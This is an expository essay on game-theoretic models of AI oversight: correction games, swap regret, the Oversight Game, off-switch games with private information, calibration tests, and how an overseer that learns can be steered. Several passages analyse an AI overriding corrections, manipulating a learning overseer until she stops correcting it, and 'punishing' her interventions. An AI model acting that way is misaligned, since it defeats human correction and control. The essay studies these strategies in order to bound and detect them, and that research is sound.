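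In the only remaining equilibrium, the AI defers and the overseer corrects in every round. She gets 7 and the AI gets 2. The charge makes the AI defer, but it also gives her no reason to let the AI go ahead.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* defines a game between two AI agents as corrigible only if it has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both agents ask the human. The correction game above has several Nash equilibria, so it would fail a test of this kind. But a single Nash equilibrium isn't enough to show that an AI with low swap regret will defer. Hartline's rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose at random, but it also has other correlated equilibria, and players with low swap regret could end up at any of them. An argument from regret therefore requires that the AI defer in every correlated equilibrium.

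### The Oversight Game and its potential function

Overman and Bayati look for a link between the two sides' payoffs that would make the AI's autonomy safe. In their Oversight Game, a fixed, trained policy proposes each action. The action goes ahead if the AI plays or the human trusts. If the AI asks and the human oversees, her oversight process may approve the action, replace it or shut the system down.

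Each side's value is its expected total reward from a given state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The game is a Markov potential game if a single function Φ of both policies tracks every one-sided change, so that when either side alone changes its policy, its value and Φ change by the same amount. The values then split into a shared part and a remainder:

AI's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

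Human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's policy

The "ask-burden" assumption is that the human's remainder does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in some state, which means she gets no separate benefit from being asked.

Theorem 1 is the guarantee from the first section that such a switch cannot harm the human if it benefits the AI. This holds because the switch does not change the AI's remainder, so the change in the AI's value equals the change in Φ, which must be zero or more if the AI benefits. The human's value changes by the same amount plus the change in her remainder, which is also zero or more under the ask-burden assumption.

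The correction game above happens to have a potential function, which makes it a useful test of how much each assumption contributes. Treat deferring as asking and overriding as playing. One possible Φ is this:

| | Overseer lets go | Overseer corrects |
|---|---|---|
| AI defers | 0 | 1 |
| AI overrides | 1 | −1 |

If the overseer lets go, the AI gains 1 by switching from deferring to overriding, and Φ also rises by 1. In the other three one-sided changes, the switching player's payoff also changes by the same amount as Φ. But subtracting Φ from the overseer's payoffs leaves 6 when the AI defers and 1 when it overrides. This remainder falls by 5, so the ask-burden assumption fails. A potential function alone doesn't protect the overseer here, because the AI's profitable switch lowers her payoff by 4, from 6 to 2.

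The ask-burden assumption therefore excludes many of the conflicts that an overseer would worry about. Overman and Bayati give two settings in which it holds. In one, both sides receive the same reward, so whatever helps the AI also helps the human. In the other, the human can correct the system only by shutting it down, and must value letting the proposed action go ahead at least as much as the AI does, which rules out actions that the AI likes and the human doesn't.

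### Shared rewards still leave two equilibria

For the experiments, Overman and Bayati gave both sides one reward, with a large penalty for an unsafe action and a small penalty each time the AI asks or the human oversees. By Theorem 2, if any safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither side can change its policy to reduce the oversight penalty without making play unsafe.

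The same game has another equilibrium, however. If the human always trusts, asking changes nothing and costs the AI something. If the AI always plays, overseeing changes nothing and costs the human something. Always playing and always trusting is therefore stable too, however large the penalty for harm. With the penalty and costs from the first experiment, and leaving later steps aside, both sides' reward at a dangerous step is:

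| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the AI always plays and the human always trusts (the top left corner), they lose 50 each time. Neither has any swap regret, because neither could have prevented the harm alone. Theorem 1 also holds there. When the human always trusts, the AI gains 0.1 by playing instead of asking, and the human's value rises by the same amount, but the unsafe action still goes ahead.

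The paper proves that a large enough penalty makes every jointly best pair of policies safe, assuming that any unsafe pair has at least some fixed chance of causing a violation. But the learning method in the experiments is only guaranteed to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, which may not be jointly best.

The outcome therefore depends on where learning starts. At the dangerous step above, the AI does better by asking when the human oversees more than one time in 500, because it then saves 50 often enough to outweigh the 0.1 it loses each time it asks. Two learners that both start by experimenting will almost certainly find the safe equilibrium. But the AI can't learn from experience that asking helps if the human has already stopped checking.

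### What the experiments found

Overman and Bayati added lava to the grid from the first section only after they had trained the AI's route and frozen it. When the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw, the system took a random action that avoided immediate danger. The simulated human could recognise lava but had no information about the goal. Both sides' initial rate of intervention was far above the threshold of one in 500, which helps to explain why they found the safe equilibrium.

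In a variant, asking reduced only the AI's reward (by 0.05) and overseeing reduced only the human's (by 0.5). The AI ended up asking at about 40% of steps and the human overseeing at about 32%, again with no violations. The paper gives a weaker guarantee when the two sides' rewards differ slightly. If the AI benefits from switching to playing, the switch can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the largest private part of either side's reward and γ is the discount factor on later rewards. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 200 points, or four times the penalty for stepping into lava. A limit this loose does little to explain the absence of violations in this variant, which is therefore an empirical finding.

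The second experiment is closer to how people use AI systems. It uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or payment services and the user's instructions leave out something important. Overman and Bayati had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, turn 144 scenarios into small decision problems, each with a few risky steps among safe ones. They used 114 for training and 30 for testing. A language model with about 30 billion parameters played both the AI and the human, with a separate trainable add-on for each role. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3 points.

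In one scenario, a user wants a smart lock to admit everyone invited by email to a party that starts at 8 PM. The assistant may misread the guest list, and it doesn't know when the access should end. The paper gives the expected reward for three ways of handling this:

| Conduct of both sides | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Ask and oversee only at the two risky steps | about +21 |
| Always play and trust | −32 |
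| Always ask and oversee | about −18 |

The second row is the worst of the three, but it is an equilibrium for the reason given above. An AI and an overseer who kept playing it would have no swap regret, even though both could be 53 points better off.

The models did not get stuck. Across ten training runs that the paper describes as successful, the average reward on the test problems rose from about −20 to +8.4. At risky steps, the AI asked more than 99% of the time and the human's model oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the AI asked 3.9% of the time and the human's model oversaw 2.7% of the time, although in one run the AI asked at 19.3% of safe steps.

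This is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate without exchanging messages. It is weaker evidence that learning leads to deference from any starting point, because the prompts already told the AI to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky, and told the other model to oversee in similar cases. Both did so at about 85% of risky steps before training had much effect. In the smart-lock scenario, acting alone at the second risky step has an expected penalty of 30, while asking has a penalty of 3, so asking is better for the AI once the other model oversees more than roughly one time in ten. The other model already oversaw much more often than that when training began. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

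### When the AI knows something the overseer doesn't

In the Oversight Game with shared rewards, both sides might settle on a bad equilibrium. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even when both sides follow the best joint policy, the AI can sometimes not defer to a rational human if each side has private information.

The model keeps the three moves of the off-switch game. Both sides receive the same payoff, waiting carries no penalty, and the human is perfectly rational. The only change is that each side sees just part of the situation.

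In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the code runs, both sides get:

| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
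|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. The human can't tell which code it has, so she refuses to let it run the code on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and allows it on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The expected payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, and the human decides as before, the expected payoff is 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The best possible AI therefore overrides the human, in the sense used here, in half of all rounds, and she is better off on average than if it always waited.

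In the same example, an AI that always waits has no ordinary swap regret, because acting at once in every round would give 0.5 instead of 1. It does have contextual swap regret when the type of code is the situation. With legacy code, waiting is worth −0.5 and acting at once is worth 1, so switching would gain 1.5 in half of the rounds, or 0.75 per round on average. Training that removed this regret would make the AI override when the code is legacy. Because the two sides share a payoff, this would also raise the human's average payoff by 0.75.

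Garber and colleagues also identify when deference is optimal. If the AI can learn nothing about the situation from its observations that the human can't learn from hers, then the AI always waits in some optimal pair of policies. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, the AI never waits in some optimal pair. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because only the human knows what the action is worth to her.

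Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. One variant of the example has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the optimal AI waits with either type of code. When she sees the full number, it waits with one type and acts at once with the other, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. She and the AI can then run the code in every case except the one that would lose 5, but only if she can infer from the AI's decision to wait which type of code it has.

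Letting the AI send messages also has an uneven effect. If it can report everything it sees, always waiting is optimal again. But if it has a limited set of messages, adding one more can change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

These results assume optimal play in a single round with free human feedback, and an AI that has not learned to play optimally may behave differently. The shared payoff may also leave out part of what the human values, so she could object even to an override that raises the payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

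## Calibrated play: forecasting the overseer and replying to the forecast

An AI can keep its swap regret low through calibrated play, which means making calibrated forecasts of what the overseer will do and choosing the action with the highest expected reward under each forecast. Forecasts are calibrated if events to which the AI assigns probability p happen in about a fraction p of the rounds where it states that probability. They don't have to be accurate in every round. If a calibrated AI puts the chance of a correction at 30% in each of 200 rounds, the overseer corrects it in about 60 of them.

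Foster and Vohra (1997) proved in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that when both sides make calibrated forecasts of each other and play a best reply to them, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Their proof treats each side separately, so it also shows what calibrated play does for the AI however the overseer behaves.

### From calibrated forecasts to zero swap regret

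Let N(p) be the number of rounds in which the AI states the forecast p, and let r(p) be the share of those rounds in which the event happens. Over T rounds, the calibration error is

C = the sum, over all forecasts p, of |r(p) − p| × N(p)/T

C is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by how often the AI used each forecast. Forecasts are calibrated if C goes to zero as the record grows. If the overseer has more than two moves, the AI forecasts a probability for each, and the condition applies to every move.

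Suppose that C is zero. The argument then has five steps:

1. Group the rounds by forecast.
2. Within each group, the overseer's moves occur exactly as often as the AI forecast, because the forecasts are calibrated.
3. The AI took the same action throughout the group, namely the best reply to that forecast. An action's average payoff in the group depends only on how often each of the overseer's moves occurred, so the best reply to the forecast was also the best reply to what happened.
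4. The AI may have taken the same action in several groups, for example by deferring both at a forecast of 0.1 and at 0.2. No substitute would have earned more in any of these groups, so none would have earned more in all of them together.
5. This holds for every action, so swap regret is zero.

Foster and Vohra state the fourth step geometrically. Each action is best against a convex set of mixtures of overseer behaviour, so any average of forecasts from that set is also in the set.

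### The same forecasts, opposite conduct

Nothing in the argument favours deferring. Suppose the overseer issues a correction in every round, and the AI forecasts the probability p that the correction is mistaken. Overriding gains the AI 1 point if the correction was mistaken and costs it L points if the correction was right. Deferring is worth 0. Overriding is then worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is positive when

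p > L/(1 + L)

Suppose the AI forecasts a 0.1 chance that the correction is mistaken in each of 1,000 rounds, and exactly 100 corrections are mistaken. With L = 4, the AI overrides only if the forecast is above 0.8, so it always defers. Overriding every time would have gained 100 points and lost 3,600. With L = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09, so the AI always overrides. It gains 100 points by overriding the mistaken corrections and loses 90 by overriding the 900 right ones, for a net gain of 10 points.

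Both AIs have the same calibrated forecasts and zero swap regret. If the overseer has the same stakes as the first AI (a gain of 1 or a loss of 4), she loses 3,500 points in total from the second AI's overrides. An auditor who knows that an AI plays calibrated replies therefore also needs to know L to tell how it will treat a correction.

Calibration does little to narrow the outcome when both sides use it. Foster and Vohra show that in almost every game, calibrated play can lead to any correlated equilibrium. In the correction game of the previous section, these equilibria include one in which the AI always defers and one in which it always overrides.

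### Where the argument can fail

The proof assumes that the AI knows its own payoffs. If the AI believes that L is 0.1 when it is really 4, it will override in all 1,000 rounds and lose 3,500 points. Its forecasts are as good as before, but its swap regret is now 3,500.

The AI's replies must also be exact, and it needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. Foster and Vohra show this with a game of matching coins, and the same problem can arise with corrections. Suppose L is 1, so an AI that forecasts 0.5 is indifferent between deferring and overriding. Suppose also that corrections alternate between mistaken and right, and that the AI forecasts 0.5 every time. If it defers to every mistaken correction and overrides every right one, each choice is a best reply to the forecast. Yet over 1,000 rounds it loses 500 points, and swapping the two actions would have gained it 500, so its swap regret is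 1,000. Foster and Vohra exclude this case by assuming that the same forecast always leads to the same action.

Real forecasts are at best approximately calibrated, and the size of the error limits the regret. In the correction example, raising the share of mistaken corrections by d raises the average value of overriding by (1 + L) × d. A gap between forecast and frequency can therefore create regret of at most (1 + L) times that gap, and so

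Average swap regret ≤ (1 + L) × C

With L = 4 and a calibration error of 0.02, average swap regret is at most 0.1. It may be much lower even when calibration is poor, because a forecasting error adds to regret only when the forecast and the actual frequency fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the AI forecasts that 10% of corrections will be mistaken and 30% are, deferring is still the right reply when the threshold is 80%, because both figures are below it.

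Each forecast must also recur in many rounds, because the observed frequency can differ from the true probability by chance in a small group. If every correction has a 10% chance of being mistaken, the share of mistaken ones typically differs from 0.1 by about 0.06 in a group of 25 rounds and by about 0.01 in a group of 900. The AI with L = 0.1 has almost no margin for such differences. If 90 of the 1,000 corrections had been mistaken instead of 100, overriding would have gained 90 points and lost 91. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that, in general, the calibration error forecasters can guarantee against an adversary falls no faster than 1/√T.

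### Calibrated forecasts without knowledge

An obvious way to forecast the overseer's next move is to use how often she has made each move so far. Game theorists call playing a best reply to this forecast fictitious play. Foster and Vohra show that it can fail, using a game devised by Lloyd Shapley in which each player has three actions. Two players who both follow the rule cycle through six pairs of actions, staying longer at each pair than at the one before, and the record of their play never comes close to a correlated equilibrium. Past frequencies are a poor forecast here because the other player's behaviour keeps changing.

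Every deterministic forecasting rule has a similar weakness. An overseer who knows the rule can issue a mistaken correction exactly when the AI puts the chance of a mistake below 0.5. Forecasts below 0.5 are then too low, and the rest are too high. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no deterministic rule is calibrated for every possible sequence of events.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against an adversary, Nature, who picks the events. A forecaster that randomises can bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature picks. Nature may know the forecasting method and all earlier rounds, but must choose each event without seeing the current random draw.

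The proof in their 1997 paper treats forecasts as actions and sets the penalty for each forecast to the squared distance between it and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not). Suppose the AI forecasts 0.1 in 1,000 rounds and the event happens in 300 of them. Its average penalty is 0.25. Forecasting 0.3 in those rounds instead would have lowered it to 0.21. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 0.1 and 0.3, so a calibration error produces swap regret in this forecasting game. The algorithm draws its forecast at random, with probabilities chosen to balance the regrets for moving away from each forecast against those for moving to it. This keeps every such regret small compared with the number of rounds.

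This helps the claim about swap regret, because an AI can achieve calibration on its own, even against an overseer who is irrational or follows no pattern. For the same reason, though, calibrated forecasts are not evidence that the AI understands the overseer.

### What a calibration test can detect

The usual test of calibration sorts the forecasts into bins. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes a version with ten bins, the first from 0 to 0.1 and the last from 0.9 to 1. The tester plots the frequency of the event in each bin against the bin's midpoint. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal.

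Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a weather forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasts for a place where it rains every other day. One alternates between 100% and 0% and is right every day, while the other is always 50%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the average squared distance from the outcome is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. An overseer who relies on the second forecast learns nothing about tomorrow beyond the average frequency of rain.

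The forecaster's own confidence isn't evidence that it is calibrated either. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, on any set of days it selects before seeing their outcomes. He considered this a problem for the theory, since no realistic forecaster should be so sure. An AI with consistent probabilities would report that it expects to be calibrated even if its model of the overseer were badly mistaken.

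Economists have looked for tests that separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this field strategic hypothesis testing. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, review the main obstacle, a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of rounds and is very likely to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, then some randomised method can pass it just as reliably without any knowledge of what is being forecast. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. Shmaya extended the result to tests that use an infinite sequence of predictions and outcomes, provided the tests are Borel, a very broad mathematical class.

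These theorems do not rule out every test, and *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass. Foster and Vohra's review explains that the test uses the forecasting method itself, including the predictions the method would have made if events had gone differently. An auditor could collect such predictions from an AI by running it on invented histories, but could hardly get them from a human expert. This is only a possible application, because the known test is a mathematical construction with no fixed deadline for its verdict.

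Whether an ignorant forecaster can pass a test also depends on its computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a fast test that such a forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on ordinary computers. The review concludes that we should be sceptical when a forecaster passes a test far simpler than itself, and an auditor's tests are usually far simpler than the large AI model being audited.

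Comparing several forecasters looks more practical. In a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, each forecaster must stay calibrated when the tester groups the rounds by what the others predicted. In the rain example, the constant 50% forecast fails on the days when the other forecaster said 100%. An auditor could check an AI's forecasts of mistaken corrections against a second model's forecasts in the same way. The comparison is most useful if one of the forecasters is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in a separate paper that several ignorant forecasters can pass a test designed to pick out the one who knows the truth.

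### Calibration within situations

Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that the forecasts be calibrated within every group of rounds on a given list, where the groups may overlap. Dagan and colleagues name multicalibration as one application of swap regret.

Foster and Vohra describe a closely related idea in their review, using "checking rules" that select rounds based on what has happened so far. Their example is a sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1. A constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated on the whole sequence, and also on the odd rounds and the even rounds separately. It fails on the rounds that follow two zeros, where the outcome is always 1. Dawid used the same idea to test a model that treats successive days as independent, by checking whether rain is more frequent on days that follow a rainy day than it is overall.

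In the example of 1,000 corrections, suppose the overseer makes 90 mistakes in the 100 rounds where she supervises an unfamiliar system and 10 in the other 900. A constant forecast of 0.1 is still calibrated overall. To be calibrated within both groups of rounds, the AI can forecast 0.9 for the unfamiliar system and about 0.01 elsewhere. The table compares the two sets of forecasts.

| Cost L of overriding a right correction | Forecasts | Overrides | Right corrections overridden | AI's total payoff | Contextual swap regret |
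|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | Calibrated in both groups | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Always 0.1 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 79 |
| 0.1 | Calibrated in both groups | 100 | 10 | 89 | 0 |

Multicalibration removes the regret that pooling different situations can hide, because the five-step argument now applies within each group. Its effect on deference depends on L. The AI with L = 4 used to defer every time and now overrides 100 corrections, 10 of which are right. The AI with L = 0.1 overrides far less than before, because its forecasts now identify 900 rounds in which resisting has a negative expected payoff. With stakes of 1 and 4, the overseer would gain 50 points from the change at L = 4 and 3,550 from the change at L = 0.1.

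Passing such a test still doesn't demonstrate knowledge. According to the review, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that for any countable list of checking rules, some randomised method is calibrated on all of them, whatever happens. The list can include every rule that a computer program can apply. Moreover, the method guarantees only that the forecasts will eventually agree with what has already happened, and they need not reliably predict what comes next. If the overseer changes how she works in round 1,001, the AI's calibration over the first 1,000 rounds doesn't show that its next reply will be good, however many groups of rounds were checked.

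### An overseer with accurate averages

The overseer also has to forecast, since she must decide which proposals to stop. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a strong enough calibration criterion must eventually agree. But the value they agree on depends on the information the forecasters use. So an overseer and an AI with different information can both forecast well and still disagree about a proposal.

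*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example of the harm this can cause. Its model keeps the moves of the Oversight Game (the AI plays or asks, the human trusts or oversees) and gives both sides the same reward. Only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the AI knows whether its proposal is sound.

In the example, a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the grasp will probably bring down the stack. The operator on the floor cannot read the sensors. She sees only what happens afterwards:

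| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if the rack is hazardous | Probability if the rack is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Item falls, minor spill | −700 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pick is 30% faster | +500 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Faster, with minor misalignment | +200 | 0 | 0.15 |

The grasp is worth −840 on average if the rack is hazardous and +430 if it is sound. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30, so her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. She would stop the grasp only if that chance exceeded 430/1,270, or about 0.34. If she doesn't take a request from the robot as evidence of danger, she will trust the proposal even when the robot asks. Asking would then only lower the payoff by 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the harmful grasp takes place although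 both would have preferred to prevent it.

Tong doesn't discuss calibrated forecasts, so reading the example as a limit of calibration is an inference from the paper. It also requires changing the model, because Tong draws the hazard once and keeps it fixed, whereas calibration concerns many rounds. Suppose the robot works on 1,000 separate racks, 300 of them hazardous, and the operator forecasts a 0.30 chance of hazard for each. Her forecasts are calibrated. She trusts every proposal, which gives 301,000 − 252,000 = 49,000 points. Stopping every proposal would give 0, so she has no swap regret. The robot has none either, because she would have trusted it if it had asked. Yet all 300 harmful grasps go ahead. If the robot asked only about the hazardous racks and she stopped those grasps, the total would be 271,000 points, after subtracting 30,000 for asking.

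The result would be safer if hazards were slightly more common. At a hazard rate of 0.35, the expected value of a grasp is −14.5, so the operator would stop it if the robot asked. The robot would then ask whenever it detected a hazard, and no harmful grasp would go ahead. At 0.30, every harmful grasp goes ahead even though the forecast is accurate, because the rate is just low enough that trusting is the best reply.

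Tong's remedy is to make asking credible. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator can infer from a request that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot isn't sure that she will mind, because some operators might value the retrieval even on a damaged rack, so it assigns probability 0.5 to her minding. Asking about hazards then raises the expected payoff by 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. Asking is worthwhile whenever that probability exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12, however rare hazards are.

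Repetition can also help if the hazard persists, as it does in Tong's model. A grasp on a hazardous rack causes a visible accident 90% of the time, and a grasp on a sound rack never does, so the operator will probably discover the hazard after the first grasp, but only once the load has fallen. The robot can also warn her by asking. If she reacts one round late, the first harmful grasp still goes ahead, but she stops the later ones. With 1,000 separate racks, neither kind of delayed learning would be enough, because she can't learn anything about the next rack from an accident or a warning at this one.

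She would do better to forecast separately for the rounds in which the robot asks and act on that forecast immediately. If the robot asks only about hazardous racks, the frequency of hazards in those rounds is 1, so a forecast of 0.30 is badly calibrated there. Multicalibration would detect this error if "the robot asked" were one of the groups. But a robot that expects her to ignore its requests never makes any, so she has no rounds in that group to learn from.

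## Whose regret is bounded: a strategic AI and an overseer who learns

An AI that knows how an overseer learns from experience can exploit her by choosing actions that influence what she will do later. Whether it succeeds depends on her swap regret, which is calculated from her payoffs. A bound on the AI's own swap regret, which is a separate quantity, limits which long-run strategies the AI can use.

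### Exploiting the way an overseer learns

In the first example, an auction, a seller offers an item each round that is worth 1/4 to the buyer half of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) asked whether the seller could earn more from a buyer who uses a "mean-based" learning algorithm, which rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best. Many standard methods with low external regret are mean-based.

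Suppose the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1. The free rounds build up a high running total for buying. When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer now loses 3/4 on each purchase, but he keeps buying until round 800, when the losses have used up the earlier gains. When it is worth 1/2, the gains last long enough that he buys until the end. The seller collects 200 between rounds 601 and 800 and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half of the time, for a total of 400 instead of 300.

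The seller can extract almost the full value of the items, here 600, by offering more options. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers, which suggests that adding more overseers who learn this way would not by itself prevent exploitation.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied the same problem in general two-player games. Their example is below, with the AI as the strategic player and the overseer as the learner. The AI's payoff comes first. The 0.1 stands for a small reward that, in the paper, shrinks as the game gets longer.

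| | Overseer plays Left | Overseer plays Mid | Overseer plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| AI plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The AI gains only if it plays Bottom while the overseer plays Right. But if she expected Bottom, she would play Mid, and the AI would lose 2.

A natural benchmark is the AI's Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a strategy, given that the overseer then replies optimally. Suppose the AI commits to playing Top with probability p. If p is below 0.5, the overseer plays Mid and the AI gets −2. If p is between 0.5 and about 0.91, she plays Right and the AI gets 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. If p is above about 0.91, she plays Left and the AI gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

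Against a mean-based overseer, the AI can do much better by playing Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The table shows the total each of the overseer's actions would have earned so far. For simplicity, we assume she always picks the action with the highest total and switches from Left to Right as soon as their totals are equal.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the overseer plays next |
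|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

The AI earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450, which is 900 in total or 0.9 per round. As the 0.1 reward shrinks, the AI's average approaches 1. The overseer earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned her more, so her external regret is zero. But in the 450 rounds where she played Right, Mid would have earned her 450 more, so her swap regret is 450.

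Hartline explains why a learner with low swap regret avoids this trap. For each action, such a learner keeps separate totals covering only the rounds in which it used that action. When the overseer switches to Right, she starts a new set of totals, and Mid is ahead after one round. She soon moves to Mid, and the AI then loses 2 each time it plays Bottom.

An overseer's low external regret does limit how much the AI can earn. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows how to calculate the most that a strategic player can earn against any learner with low external regret, which is about 1.05 per round in this game. Finding the best strategy against a particular learner may be much harder. Deng and colleagues left that problem open for mean-based learners, and *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The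 Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) both address its difficulty. An overseer should not rely on that difficulty for protection, because the AI in this example only needed to switch once, halfway through.

### The Stackelberg cap

Deng and colleagues prove that if the overseer has low swap regret, the AI's average payoff cannot exceed its Stackelberg value by more than an amount that goes to zero as the record grows. When her swap regret is exactly zero, the proof is short:

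1. Group the rounds by the overseer's action.
2. Within each group, the AI played each of its own actions in some share of the rounds. Treat these shares as a mixed strategy.
3. The overseer has no regret within the group, so her action was a best reply to that mixed strategy.
4. The AI's average payoff in the group is therefore no more than it could have earned by committing to that mixed strategy, which is at most its Stackelberg value.
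5. This holds in every group, so it holds for the whole record.

When the overseer's swap regret is small but positive, Hartline gives the bound

AI's average payoff ≤ Stackelberg value + C × overseer's average swap regret

The constant C depends on the game and can be very large. In his example, the AI plays Up or Down. It gets 1 if it plays Up and the overseer plays Left, and 0 otherwise. She gets a small amount, say 0.01, if she answers Up with Right, and 0 otherwise. The AI's Stackelberg value is 0, because Right is her best reply whenever the AI plays Up with any positive probability. But if she always plays Left, the AI can get 1 per round while her average swap regret is only 0.01, so C is 100. Even very low swap regret gives weak protection when the overseer loses little by failing to step in.

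If the overseer has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, so it is enough to guarantee the cap. An overseer who can only let the AI proceed or correct it is therefore safe from this kind of manipulation if she uses any method with low external regret. She may need low swap regret once she has a third option, such as asking for an explanation.

### When the cap forbids nothing

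The cap on the AI's average payoff restricts it only if the AI's Stackelberg value is below its highest payoff in the game. In the two-by-two correction game from the section on equilibria, both are 7, so the cap has no effect. If the AI commits to always overriding, the overseer gets 2 by letting go and 0 by correcting, so she lets go and the AI gets 7.

The AI can also come close to 7 in practice. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a strategic player can earn close to its Stackelberg value against any learner with low external regret. If the AI always overrides, each correction lowers the overseer's payoff by 2 points. If her external regret is at most 100 points over 10,000 rounds, she can correct it at most 50 times, so the AI averages at least 6.965 points per round and she averages at most 2. She has learned, as intended, to stop correcting an AI that never gives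 way.

A penalty of 1.5 per override lowers the AI's cap only to about 5.83. The AI reaches this value by overriding at random in just over a third of rounds, often enough that letting go is the overseer's best reply. Deferring would give the AI 0.5 more in each of those rounds. But if it always deferred, the overseer would always correct it, and it would get only 2.

An AI that doesn't know the overseer's payoffs has to find its best commitment by trial, which can be easier if the overseer has low swap regret. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the number of rounds needed to find that commitment grows only polynomially with the size of the game against any learner with low swap regret, but exponentially against a particular mean-based learner.

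### What the AI's own swap regret excludes

If the AI overrides a third of the time despite the charge, its average swap regret is about 0.5/3 = 0.17. A bound on the AI's own swap regret can therefore rule out this strategy even though the Stackelberg cap allows it. The same reasoning applies to other strategies in which the AI accepts a loss now to influence the overseer later.

Suppose the AI has a separate action, "punish", that it uses to discourage corrections, for instance by disrupting the overseer's work after she steps in. Each use earns it c less than deferring would have earned in the same round, and it punishes in a share s of T rounds. Replacing every "punish" with "defer" would gain c × sT points in total. Swap regret is at least as large as the gain from any one replacement, so

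Average swap regret ≥ cs

If punishing lowers the AI's payoff by 0.5 and the AI does it in 4% of rounds, its average swap regret is at least 0.02. An auditor who finds an average swap regret of 0.005 can conclude that the AI punished at a loss of 0.5 in at most 1% of rounds. The bound doesn't restrict punishments that don't lower the AI's payoff.

The result depends on listing punishment as a separate action. If the auditor counts it as an ordinary override, gains from other overrides can offset the AI's losses from punishing. Suppose the AI also overrides in another 20% of rounds and gains 0.3 each time. Replacing all overrides with deferring would then avoid a loss of 0.02 per round but give up a gain of 0.06, so the punishments add nothing to swap regret.

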